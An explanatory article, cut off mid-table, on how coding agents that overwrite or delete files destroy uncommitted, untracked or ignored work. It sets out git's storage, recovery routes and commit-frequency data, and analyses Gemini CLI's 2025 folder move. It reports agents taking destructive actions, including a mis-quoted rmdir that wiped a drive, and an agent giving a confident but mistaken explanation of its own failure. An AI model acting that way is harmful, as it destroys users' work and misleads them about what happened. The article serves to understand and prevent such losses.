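# Uncommitted work and missing version control when coding agents delete or overwrite files

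## What git saves and what it does not

A coding agent is a language model that carries out programming tasks by editing files and running commands. The model only produces text. A program called the harness, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI or Google's Gemini CLI, executes the commands and applies rules about which ones need the user's permission. Many developers run agents on their own machines, in the same folders where they work. Unless the harness restricts it, the agent can do nearly anything there that the developer can, including overwriting files and deleting directories. Since July 2025, developers have reported a number of losses caused this way.

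How bad such a loss is depends mostly on whether another copy of the work exists somewhere the command does not reach. For software, that copy usually comes from git, the version control program that most programmers use. Git keeps saved versions of the files in a folder, which is then called a repository. Unlike an online word processor, git does not save versions in the background. Someone has to run the commands that add a version to the history, and until then the newest work may exist only as a file on the disk.

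### From the disk to the remote

The working tree is the set of ordinary files that a programmer sees and edits. Saving one in an editor replaces its old contents without involving git.

Git first copies a file when the programmer runs `git add`. The command stores the file's current contents as an object called a blob and records that blob in the index, or staging area. Git's data model documentation defines the index as a flat list of files and their contents, and the next commit will consist of exactly that list. Later edits do not change the staged copy, so, as Copes points out in *Git fundamentals*, a programmer who stages a file and then keeps editing it has a staged version and an unstaged version at the same time.

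`git commit` turns the index into a commit, a record of the whole directory structure with an author, a date, a message and a link to the commit before it. Commits never change once they exist, and they take up little space. A commit that changes 2 files in a repository of 1,000 adds two new blobs and reuses the other 998. A branch is a name for the latest commit in a line of work, and `HEAD` refers to the commit the user has checked out, normally the latest one on the current branch.

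Commits exist only on the local machine until `git push` copies them to a remote, a second repository that usually sits on a server such as GitHub's. A push copies only commits, so staged and unstaged edits stay on the local machine.

Git keeps every local copy in one hidden folder, `.git`, normally at the root of the working tree. Blobs and commits are in `.git/objects`, the index is the file `.git/index`, branch names are under `.git/refs`, and a log of earlier branch and HEAD positions is in `.git/logs`. UCSB Library's *Tracking Changes* (2025), a lesson for beginners, presents this arrangement partly as a safeguard against accidentally editing or deleting an old version. It does protect against slips in an editor, but a command that deletes the project folder deletes the history too.

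An exception is a repository with several working trees, which share most of its stored history. Each extra tree has a small `.git` text file that points to the real Git folder elsewhere, so deleting that tree does not delete the commits.

### One project, six files

Suppose a developer keeps a small program in `~/projects/weather`, where `~` stands for the home directory, the folder that holds a user's documents, settings and projects. It contains six files:

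- `app.py` is in a commit from last week, which the developer has pushed.
- `parser.py` is new this morning. It is in a local commit that the developer has not pushed.
- `config.py` has an old version on the remote and a new edit that the developer has staged but not committed.
- `report.py` also has an old version on the remote. The developer has been rewriting it for two hours and has staged none of it.
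- `notes.md` is untracked. Git's *Recording Changes to the Repository* counts as tracked only the files in the last commit and any newly staged ones, and this file is neither.
- `.env` holds passwords and access keys. It is an ignored file: the project's `.gitignore` lists it, so that `git add` passes it over. Developers do this on purpose, to keep secrets off shared servers, and as a result git has no copy of it at all.

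The table shows what happens to each file under eight commands. For `config.py` and `report.py`, it covers only the new edit, because the old version survives whenever the commits do. "Gone" means that git has no copy to restore.

| Command | `app.py` (pushed) | `parser.py` (local commit) | `config.py` (staged edit) | `report.py` (unstaged edit) | `notes.md` (untracked) | `.env` (ignored) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
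| `git restore .` | stays | stays | stays | gone | stays | stays |
| `git reset --hard` | stays | stays | off the disk; blob remains for a time | gone | normally stays | normally stays |
| `git clean -fd` | stays | stays | stays | stays | gone | stays |
| `git clean -fdx` | stays | stays | stays | stays | gone | gone |
| `git stash` | stays | stays | in the stash | in the stash | stays | stays |
| Plain overwrite of that file | back from the index | back from the index | back from the index | gone | gone | gone |
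| `rm -rf ~/projects/weather` | back from the remote | gone | gone | gone | gone | gone |
| `rm -rf ~` | back from the remote | gone | gone | gone | gone | gone |

Unless the user names another source, `git restore .` copies file contents from the index into the working tree, according to Git's manual. This is why the edit to `config.py` in the table survives. Had the developer staged `report.py` an hour earlier, they would have lost one hour of work instead of two. Tower's *How to Discard Changes in Git (with git restore)*, a guide from the maker of a git client, describes the command less exactly as a return to the last commit, as people often do.

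`git reset --hard` discards more because it overwrites the index as well. Git's manual gives the example of a file with contents A on disk, B in the index, C in the last commit and D in the target commit. After the reset, the disk, the index and `HEAD` all hold D. If the user names no commit, the target is `HEAD`, and both `config.py` and `report.py` go back to their committed versions. If the target is an older commit, git also removes tracked files that the older commit lacks, so a reset to yesterday's state would delete `parser.py` from disk, though its commit would remain in `.git`. The manual also describes a safer mode, `--keep`, which aborts if a file with local changes differs between `HEAD` and the target commit.

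That row includes "normally" because the manual warns that a hard reset "may overwrite untracked files", as can happen when the target commit has a file of the same name. *Re: Git reset --hard with staged changes*, a message on the git mailing list, explains that a hard reset leaves a new file in place while it is untracked but deletes it once it has been staged. Staging `notes.md` would therefore make the file on disk more vulnerable to a reset, but it would also create a blob from which the developer could recover the text.

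`git clean` deletes files that git does not track. By default, it requires `-f` to run; `-d` extends it to untracked folders, and `-x` to ignored files. People usually add `-x` to remove build products, which a compiler can regenerate, but it also removes ignored files that can't be regenerated, such as `.env`. Git never stored these files, so there is no blob to restore them from. As safeguards, `-n` lists what the command would remove without deleting anything, and git skips untracked folders that are themselves repositories unless the user types `-f` twice.

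`git stash` saves staged and unstaged edits on a local stack and returns the working tree to the last commit. `git stash pop` brings the edits back. Tower's *How to Use Git Stash* notes that untracked files stay where they are unless the user adds `-u`. The `--all` option stashes ignored files too. The stashed edits are lost only if someone later drops the stash.

The last three rows involve no git command. A plain overwrite happens when a program writes new contents to an existing path or moves another file onto it. `rm -rf` deletes a folder and everything below it without asking, and it bypasses the desktop's trash folder. How much is lost depends on whether it also deletes `.git`. In an example in the `git restore` manual, the user deletes `hello.c` with `rm` and restores it from the index with one command. Even `rm -rf *`, typed inside the project, normally leaves `.git` and `.env` in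 place, because in the common shells the asterisk does not match names that begin with a dot. Naming the project folder itself, as in the table, deletes everything in it, including `.git`.

### Ways of getting work back

The main tool for recovering lost commits is the reflog, git's local log of every commit that `HEAD` or a branch has pointed to. In an example from Git's *Maintenance and Data Recovery*, a hard reset moves a branch with five commits back to the third, and the two newest disappear from the history. `git reflog` still lists the identifier of the newest, `ab1afef`, and `git branch recover-branch ab1afef` creates a new branch there. This recovers both commits, because each commit links to the one before it. The chapter then shows that even after the new branch and the reflog are deleted, `git fsck --full` can find the commit, because it searches the object store and prints every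 object that no other object points to.

These routes have time limits. Git deletes an object only when no branch, tag, reflog entry or other reference leads to it. According to Git's configuration manual, reflog entries last 90 days by default, but entries for commits that can't be reached from the branch's current tip, such as those a hard reset abandons, last only 30. The reflog also stays on the machine, so a fresh clone from the remote doesn't include it.

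The reflog does not record staged changes. When a hard reset removes the staged edit to `config.py` from the index, the blob stays in `.git/objects` with nothing pointing to it. According to Git's manual, `git fsck --lost-found` writes the contents of such blobs to `.git/lost-found/other`. A blob doesn't store the file's name, so the developer has to open the recovered files to find the right one. If the developer staged several versions, each is a separate blob.

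The time limit for recovering staged but uncommitted edits is shorter and less regular. Git's cleanup command, `git gc`, deletes loose unreferenced objects once they are two weeks old by default. Git runs this cleanup automatically only when there are about 7,000 loose objects or more than 50 packfiles, so in a small project a lost edit may remain recoverable for months. In a busy project it could be deleted sooner than the developer expects. The two weeks do not start with the reset, so an edit staged three weeks ago may already be old enough to delete.

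A stash is easy to recover while `git stash list` still shows it. Git keeps the newest stash at `refs/stash` and older ones in that reference's reflog. A dropped or cleared stash becomes an unreferenced commit, which may be impossible to recover, according to Git's documentation. The documentation suggests looking for it among the commits listed by `git fsck --unreachable`, which works until a cleanup deletes it.

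None of this recovers the two hours of work in `report.py`, or `notes.md` and `.env`, because git never stored them. They can be recovered only from copies that other software happened to make, including those that some harnesses make before the agent acts.

The editor is the most likely place to find the lost text. A tab that is still open may hold it in memory. Since 2022, Visual Studio Code has also kept a local history by copying a file to its own data folder, outside the repository, each time the user saves the file in the editor. By default it keeps 50 versions of a file and skips files above 256 kilobytes. The JetBrains editors keep a similar history going back several working days. This may well be enough to recover `report.py`. The editor is much less useful for files the developer never opened in it, and Visual Studio Code's history does not record what a program writes from a terminal,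 which is how many agents write. Both companies' editors normally store these copies in the home directory.

An operating-system snapshot is a copy of a whole disk's state at one moment. A Mac with Time Machine switched on takes one about every hour and keeps it on the same disk for up to a day, in a place that `rm` does not reach. Windows and some Linux file systems have similar features, but often only if someone has set them up beforehand. A snapshot taken at 2 p.m. also does not include what the developer wrote at 2.40.

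File-recovery software is the last resort. Deleting a file usually removes the entry that records where its contents are and marks the space as free, but the contents stay on the disk until new data is written over them. Recovery programs scan for these contents and often succeed on old magnetic disks. The chances are poor on a solid-state drive, because the operating system normally sends the drive a list of free blocks, which the drive may then erase within minutes. They are also poor after an overwrite, because the new contents may occupy the same blocks as the old ones.

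### Exposed work

The advice in two git guides is sound for git commands, but it assumes that the `.git` folder is still there. Git's handbook says that committed work can almost always be recovered and that anything lost without being committed "is likely never to be seen again". Wizard Zines, a publisher of short illustrated programming guides, also says that readers can get back any code they have ever committed, and warns only about `git reset --hard`, `git clean` and the form of `git checkout` that replaces a named file.

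When a program may also run `rm -rf`, a more useful category is exposed work, meaning file contents with no copy that would survive a given destructive command. `git restore .` would destroy only the unstaged edit to `report.py`, while `git clean -fd` would delete `notes.md` but leave the two hours of work in `report.py` untouched. `parser.py`, committed this morning, would survive every git command in the table but not the deletion of the project folder, because its only commit is inside that folder. Pushing that commit would protect the file, but no push would protect `.env`, which needs another kind of backup.

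The last two rows of the table show the same result for git, but the two deletions differ in which copies survive outside the project folder. After the project folder is deleted, the developer can still turn to the editor's history for `report.py`, or to a second clone in another folder. Deleting the home directory normally removes those too, along with every other project kept there and often the key the developer uses to log in to the remote. The only copies left are then on the remote, in a snapshot or on an external backup disk.

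A folder where nobody has run `git init`, the command that creates a repository, has no index, commits or reflog. As with `notes.md`, git has no copy of any file in it, so a single overwrite can destroy a file's contents.

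## How much work is uncommitted when a command runs

Running `git restore .` loses nothing in a folder where the developer has just committed everything, but it erases two hours of work in the state that `report.py` was in. Nobody seems to know which case is more typical when a coding agent runs such a command. No published study appears to report what share of agent sessions begin with uncommitted changes, or how often agents run commands in a dirty working tree (one with uncommitted changes). The available evidence is less direct and consists of a survey of version-control use, a few studies of the time between commits, one study that recorded programmers' edits as they typed, and several large collections of agent activity from 2026.

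### People who use no version control

In May 2022, Stack Overflow (2022), a question-and-answer site for programmers, asked the people taking its annual survey which version control systems they mainly used. Of the 71,379 who answered, 4.3% chose "I don't use one". The share was 1.4% among professional developers (737 of 53,374) and 17.2% among people learning to code (1,058 of 6,157).

About 5% of respondents used Subversion. Stack Overflow's *Beyond Git* (2023) explains that Subversion keeps the history on a central server. A Subversion commit goes straight to that server, so unlike a local git commit, it would survive the deletion of the project folder. However, developers cannot commit while the server is unreachable.

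The survey counted people rather than folders, and a professional who uses git every day at work may still have a folder of scripts at home where nobody ever ran `git init`. It also predates coding agents and reached people who visited a site for programmers, whereas many of the people who now build software with agents are not programmers. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 "vibe coders", who produce software by prompting and judge it mainly by running it. A third were professionals, a third were novices and a third had no programming background. The only respondents who reported never checking the generated code before using it were in the last group, while about 45% of the professionals said they always checked it. The questions covered motives, experiences, code quality and checking, but not backups. The 17% among learners is therefore the nearest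 available figure for non-programmers, and it may well be too low for people who have never taken a course that covers git.

### Time between commits

For everyone else, the amount of work at risk depends on how long they go without committing. *The Empirical Commit Frequency Distribution of Open Source Projects* (Kolassa, Riehle and Salim, 2014) measured the gaps between consecutive commits by the same person. Its data came from a March 2008 snapshot of Ohloh, an index of open-source projects, and covered 8.7 million commits by 47,548 people. The median gap was 1.67 hours, and 44.8% of gaps were under an hour. The mean was 3.2 days because a minority of gaps were very long, with one in twenty exceeding 9.4 days.

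Commit frequency also varied widely from person to person. The most active tenth of committers averaged four commits a day, while those in the middle of the ranking made one or two a week.

These are calendar times, so they include nights, weekends and holidays. A developer who commits at 6 p.m. and again at 10 the next morning has a 16-hour gap with perhaps one hour of work in it. The snapshot also recorded who committed the code, not who wrote it, so a maintainer who applied ten other people's patches in a row appears as someone who commits every few minutes.

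*Dynamics of Open-Source Software Developer's Commit Behavior* (Ma, Wu and Xu, 2013) found a similar pattern in four Apache Software Foundation projects. More than 80% of the gaps between consecutive commits were shorter than a day and a few were longer than a week, roughly following a power law. But these commits could come from anyone on the project, so the gaps describe activity in the repository better than they describe how long any one person's work stayed uncommitted.

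The best source on working time between commits is *Is It Dangerous to Use Version Control Histories to Study Source Code Evolution?* (Negara, Vakilian and colleagues, 2012). The study used a plug-in for the Eclipse editor to record every edit 24 programmers made over a total of 1,652 hours. The plug-in also captured 2,000 commits from 15 of them. Even if those 15 had worked all of the hours, they would have averaged at most 50 minutes of recorded work between commits, much less than three days. The sample is small, though, and about half of the 24 were students or interns.

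### The age of uncommitted work at a random moment

If the gaps between commits average 50 minutes, the average amount of uncommitted work when a command runs at a random moment is about 25 minutes only if all the gaps are the same length.

Suppose that a developer works steadily, starts editing again right after each commit, and always commits everything. Let T be the working time from one commit to the next. The oldest uncommitted edit is then always as old as the last commit. A random moment is more likely to fall in a long interval than in a short one, in proportion to its length, and on average it falls halfway through. The mean age of the oldest uncommitted work is therefore

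E[T × T/2] / E[T] = E[T²] / (2E[T]),

where E stands for the average over all intervals.

If every interval is 2 hours, this gives 4 / (2 × 2) = 1 hour. If half of the intervals are 0.5 hours and half are 3.5 hours, the mean interval is still 2 hours, but E[T²] rises from 4 to (0.25 + 12.25) / 2 = 6.25, and the result rises to 6.25 / 4, or about 1.56 hours. This is because the developer spends 3.5 of every 4 working hours in a long interval, where the uncommitted work is on average 1.75 hours old. Committing often in the morning therefore helps little if the developer then works through the afternoon without committing.

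Real gaps are far less even than this. If they follow a power law in which the frequency of gaps of length T falls off as T^−r, E[T²] is finite only if r is greater than 3, and any estimate from data will mostly reflect the few longest gaps in the sample.

The formula also gives very misleading results with calendar times. Kolassa and colleagues published enough percentiles to put a lower limit on the result for their data. About 60% of gaps were under 5 hours, 90% were under 4.1 days and 95% were under 9.4 days. For the mean to reach 3.2 days, the longest 5% must average at least 29 days, and the formula then gives an age of at least 8 days. Most of that time is holidays, other jobs and projects that people had drifted away from, so the result doesn't mean that a typical open-source developer has eight days of uncommitted work on disk.

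Even in working time, the assumption of steady work is a simplification. A developer who spends the first half hour after a commit reading code has no new work to lose in that time, so the formula overstates the age. The formula understates the age for someone who commits only some of the changed files and leaves the others for later. Ignored files are the extreme case. A `.env` file that the developer wrote in January and has not backed up elsewhere is still exposed in June, however often they commit.

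### Edits that no commit ever contains

Negara and colleagues are best known for a different finding, that 37% of code changes never reached version control. This figure is easy to misread here. They counted changes to elements of a program's structure, such as a statement or a variable name, and included a change in the 37% if the programmer altered or removed the same element again before committing. In one of their examples, a programmer changes a constant from 5 to 4.9 and then to 4.89 before committing, so no commit contains 4.9. About 78% of these missing changes were real edits rather than undoing something or commenting it out, so missing real edits made up roughly 29% of all changes.

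The programmer replaced 4.9 on purpose, so its loss differs from losing work to a destructive command. Such a command could have destroyed the 4.89, which the programmer meant to keep and which existed only on the disk until the commit. The 37% measures how much of the editing process a commit history leaves out. It doesn't measure how much work is uncommitted at a given moment, which could be nearly zero for a programmer who rewrites constantly but commits every five minutes.

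One could probably answer that second question from the recordings too, by computing the amount of uncommitted text minute by minute. The plug-in logged the commits and can reconstruct the code as it stood at any moment. The published analysis covered other questions, such as how often programmers commit code without testing it.

The amount of uncommitted work does affect how long a loss takes to repair. Two hours of editing usually leave less than two hours' worth of text, because the programmer spent some of that time on versions they discarded, so retyping the final version is often quicker than writing it was. Coding agents discard text at a similar rate. In *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026), a collection of almost 18,000 real agent sessions, 59.4% of the lines agents produced survived into a commit. Users deleted about 30% of the lines before committing, and agents or users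 had rewritten most of the other lines that didn't survive.

### What the data on agent sessions cover

Research on coding agents relies heavily on GitHub, which uncommitted work never reaches. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* that the traces agents leave in repositories show only part of what they do. Edits that an agent destroys before anyone commits them leave no trace there.

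The *SWE-chat* sessions come closer because they include the commands. They are from 707 public repositories whose developers had installed Entire.io, which logs agent sessions and links them to commits. In 41% of the sessions, the agent wrote at least 99% of the code that the developer then committed. In 34% the two shared the writing, and in 25% the human wrote all of it. So in about 59% of sessions, a person typed a meaningful amount of the committed code. Some of it was presumably on the disk, uncommitted, while the agent was running commands. This is about the closest published figure to the share of working trees with uncommitted changes, but it is still only a rough guide because the person may have typed the code after the agent had finished.

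The collection is also likely to miss the worst cases. It includes a session log only when the log comes with a commit, so it leaves out sessions whose output the user abandoned entirely, as Baumann and colleagues acknowledge. If an agent deleted a morning's work and the developer gave up, that session would probably not be in the data.

In *From Conversation to Contribution*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 13,360 conversations between developers and AI coding assistants and found that a commit followed 98.9% of the sessions. But they found these conversations by searching GitHub for chat logs, and a log can only be on GitHub if someone has committed and pushed it, so the figure is very weak evidence about sessions in general. It also does not measure how long the work stayed uncommitted.

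They also found that in 632 of the 1,240 repositories they analysed, the earliest chat took place before the repository was created on GitHub or at the moment it was created. In about half of these projects, the developer was therefore working with an AI assistant before there was any copy on GitHub. Some of these developers may already have had a remote on another service or a local git history, but deleting the project folder would also have deleted the local history.

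There is also some evidence on ignored files. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, examined 12,794 projects created after August 2025 and found signs of coding agents in at least 71.8% of them, against 26.5% of older projects. The `.gitignore` file listed files belonging to an agent, which can include its settings and the instructions developers write for it, in 32.4% of the new projects and 5.0% of the older ones. An entry in `.gitignore` does not prove that the file exists on anyone's disk, but if it does, it is normally as exposed as `.env`. The sample included only projects with at least 100 commits, so it excludes people who hardly ever commit.

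The companies that make the harnesses could fill the main gap in the data without much trouble. The command `git status --porcelain` prints a line for each changed or untracked file, and nothing if there are none. If a harness ran it at the start of each session and before each destructive command, and reported only whether the output was empty, the companies could measure how often uncommitted work is present.

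### From uncommitted work to losses per year

Industrial risk analysts would call uncommitted work an enabling condition, which is a state that must hold for an initiating event to lead to harm but that does not cause the event. For example, if a chemical plant runs a heat-producing reaction for three months of the year, a cooling pump failure can make the reaction run out of control only during those months. An analyst estimating the frequency of accidents would first multiply the frequency of pump failures by 0.25.

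The same reasoning gives, for coding agents:

loss frequency = frequency of destructive commands × chance that exposed work is present × chance that it cannot be recovered

It is simpler to have the second factor cover everything that git and the remote could not restore, and the third cover editor histories, snapshots and recovery software, because it is hard to know in advance what an editor or the operating system has kept.

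The company and all the numbers in this example are invented. The table counts only commands the user had not asked for.

| Command (invented figures) | Times a year | Chance of exposed work | Chance of no recovery | Losses a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `git restore .` | 80 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 24 |
| Deletion of the project folder | 15 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| Deletion of the home directory | 1 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

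The total is 29.5 losses a year. If everyone committed before each agent session, and this lowered the chance of exposed work in the first row from 0.6 to 0.2, losses from `git restore .` would fall from 24 to 8 and the total to 13.5. The other two rows would not change, because in those rows the command deletes the folder that holds the new commits. If people also pushed, the chance in the second row might fall to 0.5, which would bring the total to 11.7. It would not fall further, because files like `.env` never reach the remote. Snapshots reduce the third factor. If they halved it in every row, the original total would fall to about 15 without anyone changing their habits.

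Real numbers could easily change the ranking of these measures. But a single figure for the chance of exposed work would not be enough, even if somebody measured it, because exposure depends on the command.

The second factor is the chance that work is exposed given that a destructive command has just run. This may be much higher than the share of working time in which the tree is dirty, because people and agents usually run `git restore .` when there are changes to discard. There is also some evidence, discussed again with the laboratories' tests, that a user's own edits make destructive actions more likely. A count of sessions that start with uncommitted changes would miss both effects, along with any edits the developer makes after the session begins.

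Public reports of losses don't help estimate the first two factors either, because people have no reason to report that an agent ran `git reset --hard` in a clean folder and nothing was lost. Reports can at best help estimate the third factor. A later section gives the share of reported losses that were unrecoverable, but that share may be too high if people are less likely to post about a file they recovered in five minutes.

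The calculation counts losses without regard to their size. The interval formula gives the amount of work at stake when a loss occurs. It doesn't help estimate the second factor, because it assumes steady work, and under that assumption something is almost always uncommitted.

### How agents change the quantities

In *SWE-chat*, more than 45% of about 2 million tool calls, the actions a model asks the harness to carry out, were shell commands. An average session contained about 110 tool calls. Roughly 12 were git or GitHub commands, and about 14 more were file commands, a category that includes `rm` and `cp` as well as harmless commands such as `ls`. The published counts do not separate destructive commands from the rest. Nearly all of these calls were surely fine, but even a small error rate per command would produce many errors over 18,000 sessions.

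Agents also put more text at risk per hour. Baumann and colleagues report a median of 10.7 minutes of session time per 100 committed lines when the agent wrote practically everything (about 560 lines an hour), and 5.5 minutes when human and agent shared the writing (about 1,090 lines an hour). The second rate is probably too high, because session time excludes the time the human spent coding outside the session. Still, few people type several hundred finished lines in an hour, so an hour without a commit can now leave far more uncommitted code than it used to.

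*Agentic Much?* (Robbes and Matricon, 2026), a study of 128,018 GitHub projects, found that commits made with the help of agents were larger than those by humans alone. In Fang and colleagues' data, the median AI-related commit changed 1,789 lines across 7 files, though much of this was documentation, generated files and the like. Counting only source code, the median in the first month of AI use was 113 lines, but the mean was 2,211.

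The interval formula works for lines as well as hours, with T as the number of changed lines between commits, and its result is always at least half the mean. For these commits, that means an average of at least 1,100 lines of source code are uncommitted when the developer or the agent changes a randomly chosen line, about ten times the size of the median commit. The estimate is rough, since an agent that moves an existing file can change thousands of lines without writing any. But it suggests that most of the text at risk is in a small number of very large changes.

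Agents are likely to accumulate uncommitted changes as they work. *AtomicCommitBench* (2026) describes how an agent may try several fixes, edit many files, add tests and update the configuration before it returns one final patch. The usual benchmarks for coding agents score only whether that patch is correct, so committing along the way doesn't improve an agent's score.

However, agents do commit when asked. About one in eight prompts in *SWE-chat* concerned a git operation, and git and GitHub commands were the most common final action before an agent handed control back to the user. Developers also have frequent chances to ask, since the median Claude Code turn, from the user's prompt to the end of the response, lasted about 20 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted longer than 55 minutes. It is unclear whether gaps between commits have become longer or shorter overall. Fang and colleagues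 found that the average number of commits per month fell from 19.2 to 7.7 after a project's first recorded AI chat, but many of these projects were young and may simply have become inactive.

Uncommitted work is at greater risk when several agents share a folder. Git does not record which agent made an uncommitted edit, so when one agent runs `git restore .`, it discards every agent's unstaged edits. If four agents each run such a command at the same rate and have the same amount of uncommitted work, there are four times as many commands and each destroys four times as much, so the expected loss is 16 times that of a single agent. If each agent has its own working tree, the expected loss is only 4 times as large. It is uncertain how often agents share a folder. In 48% of the Claude Code sessions in *SWE-chat*, the main agent delegated at least one task to a subagent, a second agent it starts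 for that task, but this figure includes subagents that only read files.

However, an agent can often produce its output again. At the median rates in *SWE-chat*, 1,000 committed lines of code written almost entirely by the agent cost about $27 and took a little under two hours of session time. The second attempt will not match the first exactly. Users interrupted the agent or objected to its work after about half of their prompts, and they would have to make many of those corrections again.

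Lost work sometimes does not have to be redone, because the harness has kept a log of the session. Baumann and colleagues worked out which lines survived by starting from the previously committed version of each file and replaying the agent's logged edits in order. A developer who has lost uncommitted files can recover the original text in much the same way. This does not work for changes the agent made through shell commands, because the log may not show their effects. It also does not recover what the developer typed by hand, unless the agent read the file afterwards. Harnesses normally keep these logs in the home directory, so `rm -rf ~` deletes them along with the work.

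## Gemini CLI, July 2025: files overwritten during a folder move

In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta reported that Google's Gemini CLI had destroyed almost all the files in a folder on his Windows desktop while trying to move them. He later found the files in `C:\`, the top folder of the drive, and corrected his report on GitHub. His report was one of the first widely covered accounts of a coding agent losing files on a user's own machine, and news stories and incident databases still describe a permanent deletion.

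The overwriting that Gupta described can really happen, but it takes a slightly different command from the one Gemini CLI ran.

### The session

Gupta, a product lead at the security company Cyware, described himself as a product manager experimenting with vibe coding, not a developer. He was comparing Gemini CLI with Claude Code and kept his experiments in a separate folder, `claude-code-experiments`. He published an account, *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, and filed a bug report with the session log attached. Programmers on the discussion site Hacker News then examined the commands and their output in a thread that frontpage reproduces.

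Gupta had asked the agent to rename the folder it was running in to "AI CLI experiments" and to move the existing files to "anuraag_xyz project". The renaming failed, since Windows normally refuses to rename a folder that a running program is using as its current folder. The model recognised this and proposed to create the new folder first and then move the files into it. The two commands were:

```
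mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"
move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"
```

`mkdir` creates a folder, `..` means the folder above the current one (here the desktop), and `*` matches every file. These commands put the new folder beside the old one. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) describes the request as asking for a new folder inside the old one, which is also a reasonable reading.

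After the second command, the files were gone from the old folder but its subfolders remained, because `move *` moves only files. The agent then moved the subfolders separately.

Gupta could not find the new folder on the desktop or in the file manager, even after checking the path again, according to LatestLY's *Gemini AI Deleted Users' Files and Apologised Later*. He then asked the agent to undo the move, but this failed too, because the agent was looking for the files in a folder that was not on the desktop. The model then produced the apology that made the case famous, beginning "I have failed you completely and catastrophically". It wrote that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently", that the moves had sent the files to an unknown location, and that it was not allowed to search outside the project folder. Its shell commands had evidently reached outside that folder, so the agent had been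 able to move files to a place that it then could not, or would not, search.

### The explanation that did not fit

The statement about `mkdir` was a guess. The commenters who examined the output found no error message from that command, and the model seems to have inferred the failure from the missing folder.

Gupta expanded on this guess in his account. He warned readers that he knew almost nothing about how Windows commands work and had written the technical part with the help of AI. According to this analysis, the destination folder did not exist, so `move` treated its name as a new file name. It renamed each file in turn to `anuraag_xyz project`, replacing the previous one, until only the last file was left.

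If that had happened, there would have been a file called `anuraag_xyz project` on the desktop. One commenter pointed out that the agent's own listing contained no such file. (The analysis placed the surviving file in the original folder, which can't be right either, since the path begins with `..`.)

In any case, the `move` command doesn't work that way. Two commenters reported that when `*` matches several files and the destination does not exist, `move` stops with the error "Cannot move multiple files to a single file". A third said that Windows creates the missing folder. These accounts conflict, but the files would not replace each other under either one. Gupta cited Microsoft's documentation for `move` in his analysis, but three people in the thread read that page and did not find the behaviour he described.

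They were at least checking the right version of `move`. Windows has two common shells, the older `cmd.exe` and the newer PowerShell, and each has its own. According to a proposed change to Gemini CLI by kaluchi (2026), the program's default shell on Windows changed from `cmd.exe` to PowerShell on 16 October 2025, so Gupta's July session was almost certainly in `cmd.exe`.

### How the files could have reached C:\

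In a correction quoted in the last comment of the Hacker News thread, Gupta wrote that he had found the files after a deeper search, and he thanked another GitHub user for raising the possibility. He blamed the agent's replies and the later "analysis" by Gemini and Claude for misleading him. The quoted passage doesn't explain how the files ended up where he found them.

A likely cause is a mistake in how the harness passed quotation marks to the shell. The folder name contained a space, so the model put the path in quotation marks, as it should have. Gemini CLI runs on Node.js, a system for running JavaScript programs. Copilot (2026), in *Fix "filename, directory name, or volume label syntax is incorrect"*, a correction to an unrelated program, describes what can go wrong: Node.js puts a backslash before each inner quotation mark, but `cmd.exe` does not understand this convention. If Gemini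 CLI passed on its commands in this way, the first one would have reached Windows as

```
cmd.exe /c "mkdir \"..\anuraag_xyz project\""
```

`cmd.exe` strips the outermost pair of quotation marks and treats the added backslashes as part of the path. The remaining quotation marks only keep the space from splitting the path, which becomes `\..\anuraag_xyz project\`. In Windows, a path that starts with a backslash begins at the root of the current drive. There is no folder above the root, so `..` has no effect and the command creates `C:\anuraag_xyz project`. The same error in the second command would then move the files into that folder.

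This would explain why `mkdir` gave no error, the move succeeded, nothing appeared on the desktop and the files turned up in `C:\`. Nobody appears to have confirmed it for Gupta's session, though one commenter had already guessed that `mkdir` created the folder somewhere unexpected.

A similar error can do far more damage when the command deletes files. In *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, a post on the Cursor code editor's forum, a user describes asking an agent to move a project folder to another drive. The move worked. The agent then decided to remove the empty original folder, but nested quotation marks turned its command into `rmdir /s /q C:\`, which deletes everything on the drive that it has permission to delete. The user lost about 200 gigabytes and had to reinstall Windows.

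WinBuzzer, following Gupta's analysis, identifies the core technical failure as the lack of a "read-after-write" check, since the agent never confirmed that the folder existed before moving files into it. Such a check is a good habit and would have caught a `mkdir` that really had failed. But if the quotation marks were the problem, running `dir "..\anuraag_xyz project"` through the same shell would have garbled the path in the same way and found the folder. The only clue would have been the folder's full path, which `dir` prints at the top of its output.

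### Google's response and the uncorrected record

Google did not answer Mashable's questions before the news site published its story, according to Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*. The OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025), an AI-written entry in its incident monitor, mentions "urgent patches". But the entry combines Gupta's report with a separate security flaw that let attackers run commands and steal data, so it is poor evidence that Google fixed anything in response to Gupta.

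The later switch to PowerShell would have removed this conflict between Node.js and `cmd.exe`, though it is unclear whether Gupta's report influenced the change. The switch also introduced another quoting problem. Kaluchi found that the version of PowerShell Gemini CLI was using drops quotation marks inside arguments when it starts another program. Gupta still thought he had found a user-experience bug, but a much less severe one.

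The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, dates the incident to 21 July 2025 and includes WinBuzzer's story that the files were permanently deleted. Anyone who used such entries to estimate how often lost work is unrecoverable would wrongly count this case as a total loss. This error is separate from the bias towards reporting serious losses. It is hard to correct because a user who finds the files a few days later may mention it only in a comment under the original bug report.

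### How a move can overwrite files

The danger that Gupta's analysis described does exist when a program moves files one at a time. If the destination is an existing folder, the Windows and Linux move commands put the file inside it under its old name. If nothing exists at the destination, they use the last part of the destination path as the file's new name.

Suppose that the developer of the weather program asks an agent to tidy up by moving `app.py`, `report.py` and `notes.md` into a folder called `archive`, beside the project folder. The agent forgets to create `archive`, or ignores an error when it tries, and then runs three commands:

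| Command | What `archive` is afterwards | Left in the project folder |
|---|---|---|
| `move app.py ..\archive` | a file with the contents of `app.py` | `report.py`, `notes.md` |
| `move report.py ..\archive` | a file with the contents of `report.py` | `notes.md` |
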